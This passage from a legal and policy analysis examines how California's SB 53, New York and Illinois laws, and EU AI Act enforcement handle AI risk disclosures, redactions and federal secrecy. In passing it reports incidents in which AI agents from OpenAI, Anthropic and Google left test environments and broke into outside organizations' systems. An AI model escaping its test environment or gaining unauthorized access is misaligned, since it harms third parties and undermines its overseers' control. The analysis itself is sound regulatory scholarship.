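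SB 53's redaction rules might not have revealed the gap METR found between the internal and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. That report was far more detailed than the summaries the law requires, so it doesn't directly test the law. But a company that published only a summary could leave out the same kind of example without redacting anything.

The ban on misleading statements also has limits. The attorney general would have trouble challenging Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because the claim was literally true and only indirectly about catastrophic risk.

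Nobody outside the state government can judge the confidential half of the law in the same way, because the filings are exempt from records requests and the first yearly report will cover incidents but not the internal-use summaries. Adding a count of the summaries each large developer had filed would be useful and would reveal nothing about their contents.

### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen,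 the commissioner responsible, didn't say which companies had received the requests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them.

That summer, an OpenAI agent had left its test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had questioned both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office did so after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These requests for information were not findings that anyone had broken the law.

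The episode also shows that a report to a regulator isn't the same as a report to a legislature. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act. The accounts could both be right if the notice came after the post, or if it reached the AI Office and Benifei didn't hear of it.

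The Act may not cover such incidents. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend when a model escapes a test. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. A developer could argue that the Act excludes such a test because it is research on a model that isn't yet on the market. The Commission could answer that the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, though the developer would point out that it never meant to run one. The developer's argument would be much weaker if the model was already on sale.

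The American state laws did not clearly require a report for any of these three incidents. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone died or was hurt, or that the damage came near $1 billion. The remaining category applies only when a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company doesn't by itself meet that description, even though it is better evidence of a dangerous ability than a simulated attack.

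### Whether federal secrecy can block a state disclosure

Valid federal law overrides state law, so a state can't make a company publish information that a federal statute forbids it to reveal. The three state laws avoid most such conflicts by letting developers redact what they must to comply with federal law. A company could, for example, withhold a nuclear weapon detail that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret.

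Outside the nuclear field, classification usually wouldn't stop a company from disclosing its own finding, since the government didn't produce it. The company would still have to summarize its score of six out of ten, even if the NSA's results for the same model were classified. It would have to leave out those results and any secret threshold the agency had shared, but state law didn't require it to disclose them.

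But confidential information about a model could make the company's public report harder to write. Suppose the company's tests show that its model completed two attacks, and the NSA tells it in confidence that the model completed nine. If the company publishes its own result and adds that the model poses little risk, it may be misleading readers, and it can't cite the NSA's result to correct the impression. The safest course would be to report the two attacks and leave out the claim of low risk, though an attentive reader might notice the omission.

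A federal contract could block more disclosure than classification can, because it could cover unclassified information and wouldn't require an official to describe any harm from release. SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a testing agreement barred the developer from publishing any results for the model, including those from the developer's own tests, the developer could claim that California's disclosure duty no longer applied. California could reply that a voluntary agreement isn't a binding contract, or that the agreement covers only the government's tests.

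New York and Illinois have no such exception. A developer there would have to show that the redaction was necessary on one of the permitted grounds, or that federal law overrode the state's disclosure requirement. Federal contractors have some support for the second argument in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), where the Supreme Court held that a military contract can displace conflicting state liability rules. That case was about a helicopter's design, and it isn't obvious that a court would extend it to a company's test results.

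The same agreement probably wouldn't justify redactions in Europe. The Code allows redactions in the AI Office's copy only if national security laws require them, and a promise to an agency isn't a law. An American company might therefore have to show European officials a result it had promised the US government it would keep private. Properly classified information is different because US law forbids the company to share it.

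The federal government could also act against the state laws directly. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them, as the FRONTIER Act would have done in its original form.

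Officials who want to keep a particular finding quiet can more easily do so by asking the developer. The state laws let the company make the initial decision about whether a redaction is necessary for national security, and a call from the NSA would give it a justification. A state attorney general could challenge the redaction, but might need secret evidence to win. The company would still have to describe and justify what it had removed, as far as the security concern allowed, so readers could normally tell that something was missing.
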